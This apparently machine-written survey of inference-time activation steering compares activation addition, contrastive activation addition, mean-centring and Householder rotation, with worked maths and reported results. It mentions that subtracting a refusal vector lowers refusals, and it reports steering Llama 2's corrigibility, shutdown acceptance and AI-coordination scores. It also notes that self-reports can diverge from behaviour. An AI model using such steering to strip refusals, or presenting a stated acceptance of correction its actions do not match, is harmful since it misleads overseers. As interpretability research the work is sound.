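# Activation steering at inference time: in-context vectors, difference-of-means vectors, clustered steering and spectral editing compared

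## What it means to steer a language model through its activations

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while generating text. The prompt and the weights learned in training stay the same. The usual method is to add a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one or more points in the computation. Researchers have used steering to make models produce less toxic or false text, flatter users less, and refuse harmful requests more often. Subtracting the numbers that increase refusals makes a model refuse less often, so the technique can also be misused.

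### How a transformer gets from one token to the next

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The model looks up each token in a table, called the embedding matrix, to get a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The vector has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the GPT-2 model and 32 in the Llama model.

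A layer has two parts, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in detail. An attention block gathers information from the current token and the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so the vector for one token after layer ℓ is

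h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds its output back to it. That output stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation or hidden state.

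After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by another table, the unembedding matrix, to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each prediction comes from the vector at the last position. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, this is the only position with access to the whole input, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

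### The basic edit

The simplest form of steering replaces an activation h with

h' = h + αv,

where v is the steering vector, a list of numbers as long as h, and α is the steering strength. If h were (2, −1, 3), v were (0, 1, 1) and α were 2, the edited activation would be (2, 1, 5). A positive α pushes towards the concept that v stands for and a negative α pushes away from it. Since layers add to the stream and do not replace it, the added αv travels on towards the output. Every later layer also reads the shifted stream and so computes a different update from the one it would have made.

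Prompting changes the input instead. An instruction such as "be polite" takes up tokens and has no setting for slightly more politeness, but prompting is still a hard baseline for steering to beat. Fine-tuning changes the weights by further training on examples, and the change applies to every later use until someone restores the old weights. LoRA, a popular version that needs fewer resources, freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. Papers differ on where fine-tuning ends and steering begins. The ReFT family of methods trains small edits to activations. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) counts ReFT as fine-tuning, while *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists a member of the family among the steering methods.

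### Where the idea came from

The term "steering vector" dates from 2022. Subramani's retrospective, *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), traces the idea to 2019 work on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers, in which adding a single vector could make a frozen model reproduce a chosen sentence. Subramani, Suresh and Peters did the same with the smallest GPT-2 in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). For each target sentence, they added a random vector to the model's hidden states and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model produced the sentence. The results scored over 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences.

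A second experiment in the same paper is closer to what people now mean by steering. Subramani and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant-review sentences, optimised a steering vector for each, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. Adding a multiple of the result to a sentence's own vector could flip its sentiment. "The desserts were very bland" became "very tasty" at a multiple of 1.5. Steering from positive to negative worked less smoothly. "The taste is excellent!" did not change at 0.5 or 1.0, became repetitive text about bitter taste at 1.5, and came out as "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.0. Most later methods skip the per-sentence optimisation and average the model's own activations, but choosing the right strength is still difficult.

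### The assumption behind a single vector

The usual justification for steering with a single vector is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a high-level concept, such as politeness or truthfulness, as a direction in activation space (the space of all possible activations at a layer). If the hypothesis is right, moving an activation along that direction adds more of the concept and leaves the rest unchanged. There are reasons to doubt this assumption. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that many non-linear steps separate a layer's activation from the output token, and the effect of one vector can vary widely from prompt to prompt.

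Finding the direction takes some elementary geometry. The mean of a set of activations is their average, taken entry by entry. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions match, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The principal direction of a set of vectors is the line along which they spread out most.

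### Five choices that every method makes

A steering vector captures whatever differs between the two sets of texts used to build it, including unintended differences. The first precaution is to use many examples. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over hundreds of contrastive pairs to cancel noise, where an earlier method used a single pair. More examples do not remove a systematic bias, however. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) showed this with datasets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. The difference-of-means vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so it was mostly a topic vector, and its steering score dropped from 0.565 to 0.306.

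A text has one activation per token, so a method must choose which token's activation to read or combine several. Many methods read the last token, because only its activation is computed from the whole text. For multiple-choice data, the natural choice is the token that carries the answer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) instead averages over all the tokens of each text. A method must separately choose where to add the finished vector. Some methods shift only the first token, others every token of the prompt, and others every token after the prompt.

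**Which layers to edit.** Steering tends to work in the middle layers but not in the first or last ones. In the 2022 experiments on GPT-2, adding the vector at layer 6 of 12 gave a BLEU score of 100, against 34 at the embedding and under 7 just before the output. The best depth depends on the model. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) searched for the best layer for seven behaviours in four models and chose layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 but 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The best layer for steering can also differ from the layer where a concept is easiest to detect. In one model that takes in speech, images and text, detection peaked at layer 27 and steering at layer 20 (*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, 2026).

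The most common way to edit activations is to add a vector to them. Other methods project activations onto some directions and away from others, or shift different groups of activations differently. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation within a plane without changing its length. Hsu and colleagues also add a vector, but compute its strength α from the activation at each token, arguing that a fixed strength pushes some inputs too little and others too much.

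Researchers usually choose the steering strength, α, by grid search: they generate text with a range of values, score it and keep the value that scores best. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in a simplified, perfectly trained model, the cross-entropy (the model's average surprise at real text, so lower is better) rises in proportion to α² when α is small. Because there is no linear term, a small push in either direction always raises the cross-entropy, but only slightly. They also showed that when α is very large, the output of a real transformer stops depending on the prompt. They tested their predictions on eleven language models and found the same U-shaped cross-entropy curve around α = 0. At α = 200, a model steered towards joy ranked words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among its most likely next tokens.

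That result is compatible with a finding by Yang and colleagues that weak steering improved some scores on unrelated tests, though the two seem slightly at odds. The theorem concerns average prediction over all the training text, and steering that makes the average slightly worse can still help on one particular test.

### How experiments score a steered model

Two questions need separate measurements: whether the unwanted behaviour went away, and what else changed.

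The standard tool for measuring toxicity is a classifier, a separate model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be toxic. It takes little compute and gives repeatable results, but it measures only toxicity, so a steered model that endlessly repeated one harmless word would still score as non-toxic.

Multiple-choice tests measure steering without having the model generate text. The experimenter offers two answers, only one of which shows the behaviour, and records which one the model picks or how much probability it assigns to each. These scores are precise but can be a poor guide to free text. Raj selected vectors on two-choice questions and then had a language model grade open-ended answers from 0 to 4. The result carried over for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where the mean grade was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with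 positive steering. It did not carry over for hallucination, where steering in either direction raised the mean grade from 1.86 to about 2.08.

Model judges of that kind have become common because they can grade any quality that a rubric can describe. Yang and colleagues ask a judge for three marks from 0 to 2, for expression of the target concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and combine them by the harmonic mean:

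overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency),

with the result set to 0 if any mark is 0. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Marks of 2, 2 and 0 give nothing, so a model cannot make up for gibberish by stuffing it with the concept. How far to trust the judge is another matter. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 outputs and got the same ranking of methods as their judge gave, while Raj did no such check against human ratings.

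Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Measuring the steered model's perplexity on ordinary text shows whether steering has damaged its general grasp of language, while measuring an unsteered model's perplexity on the steered model's output shows whether that output reads like normal text. Experimenters also test steered models on unrelated tasks, such as MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics word problems). The damage they find depends on which tests they pick. Raj chose steering strengths that kept scores on three benchmarks, including MMLU, within three percentage points of their original values. Perplexity on Wikipedia text still rose by 6.63% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, which was not one of the three benchmarks, fell by about 10 points. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the drop was within the margin of error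 in most individual cases, but the average drop is hard to dismiss.

### Why equal strength is not a fair comparison

Running two methods at α = 1 doesn't show which is better, because α has no common unit. Its effect depends on the length of v and the length of the activation that v is added to, and both vary. *Angular Steering* reports that activations grow steeply longer with depth in every model tested, and *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds that they grow with model size, yet papers usually give α in raw units. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of steering in a model that handles images and text, activations at the relevant layers had lengths of roughly 244 to 391, while the steering directions had lengths of 33 to 59. Defining one unit of α as the length of the activation instead of the length of the direction would have made the push about seven times larger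 and ruined the output.

A partial remedy is to state the size of the push as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. Raj does this with η, the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the unsteered activations. This works reasonably well within a single layer because activation lengths there are fairly uniform. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found that they varied by under 9% around the mean in the later layers of its four main models. Across layers and models, η at least puts the numbers on one scale.

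But vectors of the same length can still have very different effects. Raj compared learned vectors with random vectors of equal length. The learned vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the random ones shifted it by almost nothing. A rotation is also set by an angle rather than by α, so "equal strength" has no meaning for some pairs of methods.

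A fairer comparison increases the strength of each method until they all have the same effect, then measures the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at α = 1 method A cuts toxic outputs by 10% and raises perplexity by 2%, while method B cuts them by 40% and raises perplexity by 15%. We can't tell from this which is better, so we increase α for A until it also cuts toxic outputs by 40%. A is better at that level if it then raises perplexity by 8%, but worse if it raises it by 30%. We can also fix the permitted damage and compare the effects. Raj allows a loss of one, three or five percentage points on the protected benchmarks and looks for the largest change in behaviour within that limit. Xenos and colleagues take each method's best effect among the settings where fluency and relevance both stay above 85%.

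Yang and colleagues plot the full curve of effect against side effects for each method, which is the most informative option but takes the most work. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead choose the strength that gives each method the most control on calibration data, then keep it fixed for every later test. This is close to how a company would deploy a steered model, but it is a weaker way to compare methods, because a method can seem to have worse side effects only because it was set to a higher strength.

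## Contrastive activation addition: one vector from a difference of means

The simplest way to build a steering vector is to run a model on two texts, one that shows the desired quality and one that shows its opposite, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) did this with pairs as short as "Love" and "Hate", and named the method activation addition, or ActAdd. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), introduced four months later, averages this difference over hundreds of pairs.

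### Activation addition: a single pair of prompts

ActAdd needs two prompts, a layer and a steering strength. It pads the shorter prompt with spaces so that both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and records the activations that enter the chosen layer. It then subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's, which gives one difference vector per token position. When the model processes the user's prompt, ActAdd multiplies these vectors by the strength and adds them to the activations entering the same layer, the first vector at the first token, the second at the second, and so on until all the vectors have been used. Building the vectors takes two passes through the model and no training.

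GPT-2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, completed "I hate you because" with an insult. Adding the activations for "Love" minus those for "Hate" changed the completion to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Adding the activations for "Love" minus those for blank space did not stop the insults. This is probably because the activations for "Love" mostly encode features unrelated to affection, such as being a single capitalised word at the start of a text. "Hate" shares these features, so subtracting its activations removes them.

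Turner and colleagues tested the effect more carefully with a vector for weddings. When they added it at layer 6, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it. In a separate test, the steered model's perplexity was 0.875 times its normal value on sentences about weddings and 0.994 times on other sentences. When they instead placed the word "weddings" in front of each sentence, the ratios were 0.890 and 1.132. The vector was therefore more selective than the prompt, although a one-word prompt is a weak baseline.

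The same researchers tested whether the vector just acts like an extra word in the input. They took the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added the difference at layer 20. This made the text only slightly angrier, if at all. The difference between the activations at layer 20 produced abusive text, so most of the vector's effect comes from the earlier layers.

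Steering reduced toxicity modestly. In OPT, an open model from Meta, the "Love" minus "Hate" vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised the output's perplexity, measured by a separate model, from 8.9 to 13.8. In Llama 3 8B, toxicity fell from 0.114 to 0.108 and perplexity rose from 6.3 to 6.7. The effect on sentiment was larger. When the task was to continue a negative film review in a positive tone, Llama 3's success rate rose from 41.7% to 66.9%, but perplexity rose from 6.1 to 15.2.

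Turner and colleagues describe the sentiment result as state of the art, but this overstates it because the competing methods ran on older models. On OPT, a competing method that adjusts the output probabilities succeeded 62.4% of the time, compared with 56.4% for ActAdd. ActAdd's text was much more fluent, with a perplexity of 21 compared with 67 for the other method.

A single pair is also a small sample. Two vectors that had worked on GPT-2-XL, one for anger and one meant to make the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, failed on the original 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

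### Contrastive activation addition: an average over many pairs

Nina Panickssery and colleagues introduced CAA in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The ACL 2024 version lists the first author as Nina Rimsky, and many later papers cite it under that name.

Each contrastive pair starts from a multiple-choice question with two answers. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One copy of the question ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other copy ends with the other letter. CAA runs the model on both, reads the activation at the letter, and subtracts. If w_i is the activation for the behaviour in pair i, u_i is the activation for its opposite, and there are n pairs, the steering vector is

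v = (1/n) Σ (w_i − u_i).

The two copies of each question are identical up to the answer letter, so the question's own content largely drops out of each difference. Every difference still contains the difference between "A" and "B". If "A" is the answer that shows the behaviour in half of the questions and "B" is in the other half, that part cancels in the average, though not in any single pair. During generation, CAA adds αv at every token after the user's prompt, whereas ActAdd edits only the first few tokens of the prompt.

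### Why the mean of the differences is the difference of the means

CAA subtracts within pairs and then averages. Averaging each group first and then subtracting gives the same vector. The proof takes one line, because a sum of differences can be regrouped into a difference of sums:

(1/n) Σ (w_i − u_i) = (1/n) Σ w_i − (1/n) Σ u_i = mean of wanted − mean of unwanted.

The vector therefore does not depend on how wanted and unwanted examples are paired. Shuffling the pairs changes the individual differences but not their average. Pairing is still useful when collecting the data because it puts the same questions in both groups, which keeps the vector from picking up a difference in topic. Methods that use the individual differences, for instance by taking their principal direction, can give a different result after a shuffle.

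A small example, in which each activation is a pair of numbers, shows the calculation and its main weakness. The unwanted activations fall into two groups, one along each axis.

| Group | Unwanted | Wanted partner | Wanted − unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 1) | (2, 0.5) | (−2, −0.5) |
| First | (4, −1) | (2, −0.5) | (−2, 0.5) |
| Second | (0, 5) | (0, 2.5) | (0, −2.5) |
| Second | (0, 3) | (0, 1.5) | (0, −1.5) |

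The unwanted mean is (2, 2) and the wanted mean is (1, 1), so the difference of means is (−1, −1). The four differences in the last column add up to (−4, −4), and dividing by four gives (−1, −1) again.

The first unwanted group is centred on (4, 0). At α = 1 the vector moves this centre to (3, −1), but the wanted points of that group are centred on (2, 0). The first coordinate has moved half as far as it should, and the second should not have moved. This is still the best strength, reducing the distance to (2, 0) from 2 to about 1.41. At α = 2 the centre lands on (2, −2), as far from (2, 0) as it was at the start. The second group has the same problem with the axes swapped, because the correct shift for each group is along one axis and the average of the two shifts is diagonal.

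*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises the related objection that CAA ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. An activation at (2, 0) is shifted by the same amount as one at (4, 0) and ends up at (1, −1). With real models, the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs.

### What CAA did to Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues tested steering for seven behaviours at every layer of the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Steering worked best around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. The first layers may work poorly because the activations for the two kinds of answer are not yet separate there. For refusal in the 7B model, they were mixed together at layer 9 and visibly separate at layer 10.

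The vector from layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, sometimes better at earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Vectors from the base model also steered the chat model, which suggests that chat training left these directions largely intact.

The table gives the results at layer 13 with the vector subtracted (−1), absent (0) and added (+1). The multiple-choice figures are the average probability, over 50 held-out questions, of the answer that matches the behaviour. GPT-4 graded the free-text answers from 0 to 10.

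| Behaviour | Pairs | Multiple choice, 13B (−1 / 0 / +1) | Free text, 7B (−1 / 0 / +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 360 | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 290 | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward (preferring rewards now) | 950 | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
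| Survival instinct (high = accepts shutdown) | 903 | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

The name "survival instinct" is misleading, since a high score means that the model accepts being switched off.

Most of the vectors work, but these figures don't fully support the paper's claim that CAA steers all seven behaviours in both formats. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy on the multiple-choice questions, though it raised it in free text. By contrast, the refusal vector in the 7B model moved the multiple-choice probability of the refusing answer from 0.74 down to 0.42 or up to 0.89, but hardly changed the free-text grades. The researchers also found that larger multipliers made the text worse, which limits how much raising α can help.

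Their conclusion that CAA barely affects general ability may be too strong. They converted MMLU, the exam benchmark, into questions with two options and measured the average probability of the right answer. The unsteered 13B model scored 0.63, and the steered versions scored between 0.57 and 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score to 0.57 and subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 0.58, and these are the two edits a developer would be most likely to want.

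The vectors can be combined with a system prompt (instructions that the model reads before the user's message). In the 13B model, the prompt alone raised corrigibility from 0.57 to 0.79, the vector alone raised it to 0.83, and the two together raised it to 0.93. The combination scored highest for five of the seven behaviours, but for sycophancy and refusal, the prompt did better without the vector.

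*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extended the refusal experiment to the 70B model, adding the vector at every token position.

### Which activations to average

CAA specifies how to turn activations into a vector but not which activations to collect. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only that choice. They took activations from an instruction and question without an answer, the same text with an answer, or the answer alone. For each, they used either the last token's activation or the mean over all tokens. They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 20 targets, including mentioning dogs, sounding angry, refusing, and talking nonsense. They counted an output as a success only if it showed the target and was still readable.

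| Source text | Last token | Mean over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The source with no examples of the behaviour works best, and the one made up entirely of the behaviour works worst. Ye and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of state. Just before a behaviour begins, in what they call an execution-boundary state, the activation encodes what the model is about to do. After the behaviour appears in the text, the activation encodes what the text already contains, which may be easy to detect but is less useful for producing the behaviour elsewhere.

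Ordinary answers make it hard to separate being about to produce a behavior from having already produced it, because a model halfway through an angry reply is also about to continue it. Tasks with one-word answers separate them better. For antonyms, the researchers compared the state after "big", just before the model produces "small", with activations from a text that already includes "small". Across 16 such tasks, the states before the answer steered far better. The researchers also removed the component along a direction found in these states from the vectors built from prompts with answers. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, so those vectors worked partly because they contained the same signal.

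This matters for CAA, which reads its activations after the answer letter. The most similar method in the table, which reads the prompt and answer at the last token, succeeded only 24.8% of the time. But it used complete answers, while a CAA text stops at the letter, before any explanation. Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2 typically went on to justify the answer letter it was given. The letter may therefore be closer to an execution boundary than the low score suggests.

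Boundary states also encode information unrelated to the target behavior. Suppose the model reads an instruction to talk about dogs, three examples, a question about stress, and the start of an answer, "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". Its state at "my" encodes the upcoming mention of a dog, but also the question, the chat format and the grammar of an unfinished sentence. **Tail subtraction** runs the model a second time on only the last question and the start of the answer, then subtracts that state from the first. The difference mainly reflects the effect of the instruction and examples. The two states had a cosine similarity of 0.77 in Gemma 2 and 0.82 in Qwen2.5, so they had a lot in common for the subtraction to remove.

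By the identity above, averaging these residuals still gives a difference of means. Only the second group has changed, from examples of the opposite behaviour to the same texts without the part that calls for the behaviour. The change matters a good deal:

| Model | No subtraction | Opposite or neutral examples subtracted | Tail subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.8% | 60.1% | 86.3% |
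| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 34.8% | 54.6% |

These are the best scores over a grid of layers and strengths, so they are inflated for every method. When the researchers chose the settings on separate questions, using the last token of the prompt still scored 20 to 29 points higher than using the mean over the answer. They did not repeat this check for tail subtraction, so the exact size of its gain is less certain, but the gain appears in all three models.

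### Steering what a model says about itself and what it does

The source of the activations can also determine which kind of behaviour changes. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built risk-taking vectors in nine ways and tested them on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Six of the nine methods used a plain difference of means at the last token of the prompt. The methods drew on four kinds of material: instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game, the model's own choices in that game, descriptions of people who like or avoid risk, and general personality profiles that never mention risk.

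Two games from psychology measured the model's behaviour. The player keeps turning over cards in one and pumping up a balloon in the other, earning rewards but risking a loss. Two questionnaires measured how the model described itself. An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors.

Vectors from descriptions of people and personality profiles changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and test, but changed play in none of 40. Vectors from the model's own choices had a large effect on play in all 16 combinations, though only 7% of that effect carried over to the other game. Their median effect on self-description was no bigger than a random vector could produce.

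Vectors from task instructions seemed to affect both play and self-description, passing the threshold in 11 of 16 combinations for play and 24 of 32 for self-description. But one of the instructions told the model to flip "as many cards as possible", so a vector built from it might simply push the model towards large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the components for twelve such superficial features, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on play, compared with 74% for the own-choice vectors.

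The directions for play and for self-description were nearly at right angles. Removing from one kind of vector what it shared with the other left 92% to 102% of its effect, so the researchers could combine the two freely. When they added a play vector and a self-description vector with the same sign, both measures moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the sign of the self-description vector, the measures moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model could describe itself as cautious while playing more recklessly.

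This makes the Llama 2 results harder to interpret. A vector that changes a model's answer when it is asked whether it consents to being unplugged may not change what the model would do as an agent able to resist. The risk-taking study covers only one trait and single decisions, so it doesn't prove that steering also affects answers and behaviour differently for corrigibility. It does mean that researchers need to test the behaviour itself before they claim to have steered it.

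### Does adding a vector make activations the wrong length?

Adding αv changes an activation's direction and its length together. The new squared length is

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h·v) + α²‖v‖²,

where h·v is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results). The last term takes over as α grows. In the example above, (4, 0) has length 4. At α = 1 it becomes (3, −1), with length 3.16, and at α = 10 it becomes (−6, −10), with length 11.7.

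Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, argue that this is a basic flaw because activations within each layer have fairly uniform lengths. A small α keeps the length about right but changes few answers, and a large α gives activations lengths that the model never normally produces. Their evidence comes from inference-time intervention (ITI), a 2023 method that adds difference-of-means vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, ITI at α = 15 switched 8.6% of Llama 2 7B's answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, and raised accuracy from 29.6% to 33.7%. At α = 200 it switched 34.2%, but accuracy fell to 23.7%.

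Their alternative, Householder Pseudo-Rotation (HPR), turns the activation and keeps its length. It works in four steps at each edited layer.

1. A linear probe (a simple classifier with one weight per entry of the activation) labels the activation a as wanted or unwanted. HPR leaves wanted activations alone.
2. If a is unwanted, HPR reflects it across the boundary between the two classes. With θ as the probe's weights, the reflection is r = a − 2(θ·a / θ·θ)θ, which has the same length as a.
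3. A small neural network looks at a and predicts the angle γ₁ by which it should turn.
4. HPR rotates a towards r by that angle. With γ₂ as the angle between a and r, the result is [sin γ₁ · r + sin(γ₂ − γ₁) · a] / sin γ₂.

Suppose a is (4, 0) and θ is (−1, 1). Then θ·a is −4, so the probe labels a as unwanted. The reflection is (0, 4), at an angle of 90° from a. If the network predicts 60°, the result is about (2, 3.46), which also has length 4.

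On the same TruthfulQA questions, HPR raised Llama 2's accuracy to 51.8%. It raised Llama 3 8B's from 36.4% to 52.3%, compared with 39.9% for ITI, but Mistral 7B's only from 54.3% to 55.0%, well within the margin of error. Reflection without the predicted angle had almost no effect. HPR also barely changed perplexity on Wikipedia text, which was 13.72 compared with 13.71 for plain Llama 2, while ITI raised it to 14.2 at α = 15 and to 134 at α = 50.

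HPR also improved multiple-choice accuracy on tests of bias, ethics and toxicity. On toxicity, accuracy rose by 1 to 1.5 points in the two Llama models and by 6.6 points in Mistral. The largest gain, from 21.7% to 60.9% on ethics, deserves little weight because all the scores on that test are multiples of 1/23, which suggests that it had only 23 questions.

HPR's large lead over ITI also shrinks when the model writes its own answers. Llama 2 scored 42.3% with HPR, 41.6% with ITI and 38.4% without steering, based on an automatic comparison with true and false reference answers.

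It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from preserving length, because HPR also differs from ITI by deciding which activations to edit and computing a separate angle for each. As a fairer control, Pham and Nguyen trained a network to predict a separate vector to add to each activation. It reached only 33.7% on Llama 2 and made Llama 3 worse, which supports rotation. But the control isn't conclusive, because predicting thousands of numbers is harder than predicting one angle.

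Length itself may not do the damage, because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a roughly standard size before each attention or feed-forward block, which hides much of a change in length. But rescaling doesn't change the share of the activation that comes from the steering vector. Turner and colleagues calculated that their anger vector, at its working strength of 10, was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to, so about 90% of what later layers received at those tokens came from the vector. GPT-2-XL still wrote coherent text, perhaps because ActAdd changes only the first few tokens of the prompt. CAA edits every token after the prompt, so it has less room for error.

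Rotation limits this problem because rotating by a modest angle keeps most of the original activation. But rotation cannot change an activation's length, which rules out some useful edits. In the example with two groups, every wanted activation points the same way as its unwanted partner and is half as long, so no rotation can take (4, 0) to (2, 0). Whether rotation is the better choice depends on how much real behaviours differ in direction and how much in length.

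## Mean-centring: steering from a single dataset with no opposite

A difference of means needs two sets of examples, and for some behaviours only one exists. Fantasy stories, for example, are easy to collect but have no obvious opposite. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, proposed a way to steer with one set. They average a model's activations over the examples, then subtract its average activation over general text. The alternatives at the time needed an opposing prompt (as in activation addition), a short description of the behaviour, or a sparse autoencoder, which is a network that breaks activations down into many separate features and takes a lot of compute to train.

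### Why activations are not centred on zero

In many language models, activations share a large common component, so they sit around a point some distance from the origin. If they pointed evenly in all directions, their average would be close to zero. This unevenness is called anisotropy. Older word vectors such as word2vec had it too, and in 2018 Mu and Viswanath improved them by subtracting their mean and then removing the few directions that still dominated. Mean-centring applies the first step to steering.

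Jorgensen and colleagues measured the offset by taking the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations, which is near 0 when there is no offset. This average was above 0 at every layer of all four sizes of GPT-2. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, also had a substantial offset, but Llama 2 had a much smaller one. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, describe transformer activations in general as highly anisotropic, but the degree evidently varies between models.

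The offset also makes unrelated concepts look alike. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts the average activation over 100 baseline words from each concept's activation, because the offset would otherwise dominate the cosine similarity between any two concepts.

### How subtracting the mean recovers the behaviour

Suppose that each activation in the target dataset is a sum of three parts:

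x_i = a_i f + b + n_i.

Here f is the direction of the behaviour, a_i is how strongly example i shows it, b is the offset common to all activations, and n_i is noise, meaning everything particular to that example. If the noise is independent from one example to the next and has an average of zero, it cancels out over many examples:

mean of target ≈ a f + b,

where a is the average of the a_i. General text has the same offset but, by assumption, no consistent behaviour, so its mean is approximately b. Subtracting gives

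v = mean of target − mean of general text ≈ a f.

In a two-dimensional example, the offset is b = (10, 0) and the behaviour is f = (0, 1). Two target activations with opposite noise, (10.5, 1.3) and (9.5, 0.7), have a mean of (10, 1). The cosine similarity between this raw mean and f is 1/√101, or about 0.10, so the two are almost at right angles. Steering with the raw mean would push an activation ten units along the offset for every unit along the behaviour. Subtracting the offset from the mean leaves (0, 1), which is f.

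A second behaviour, (0, −1), is the opposite of the first. Its raw mean is (10, −1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with (10, 1). Without centring, vectors for opposite behaviours would point in nearly the same direction.

An ordinary difference of means also removes b, because both groups contain it. This may be why earlier methods worked without an explicit centring step, as Jorgensen and colleagues suggest for activation addition. Mean-centring is a difference of means with general text as the second group.

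However, the estimate of b has to be accurate. If the mean of general text were estimated as (9.5, 0), an error of only 5%, the steering vector would be (0.5, 1) and its cosine similarity with f would drop to 0.89. The researchers estimated b for GPT-2 from 200 short web documents from an open reconstruction of its training data.

Under this derivation, anything all the target examples share also counts as part of the behaviour. For the experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote 200 fantasy, 200 science fiction and 200 sports stories, each at most ten lines long. A vector built from one genre's stories can therefore encode "short story by GPT-3.5" as well as the genre.

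### What the vectors encode

One way to inspect a steering vector is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as if it were a final activation, and see which tokens score highest. The researchers did this for the three genres at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL.

| Genre | Top tokens with centring | Top tokens without centring |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | enchanted, mystical, magical, awakened, sorce | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful |
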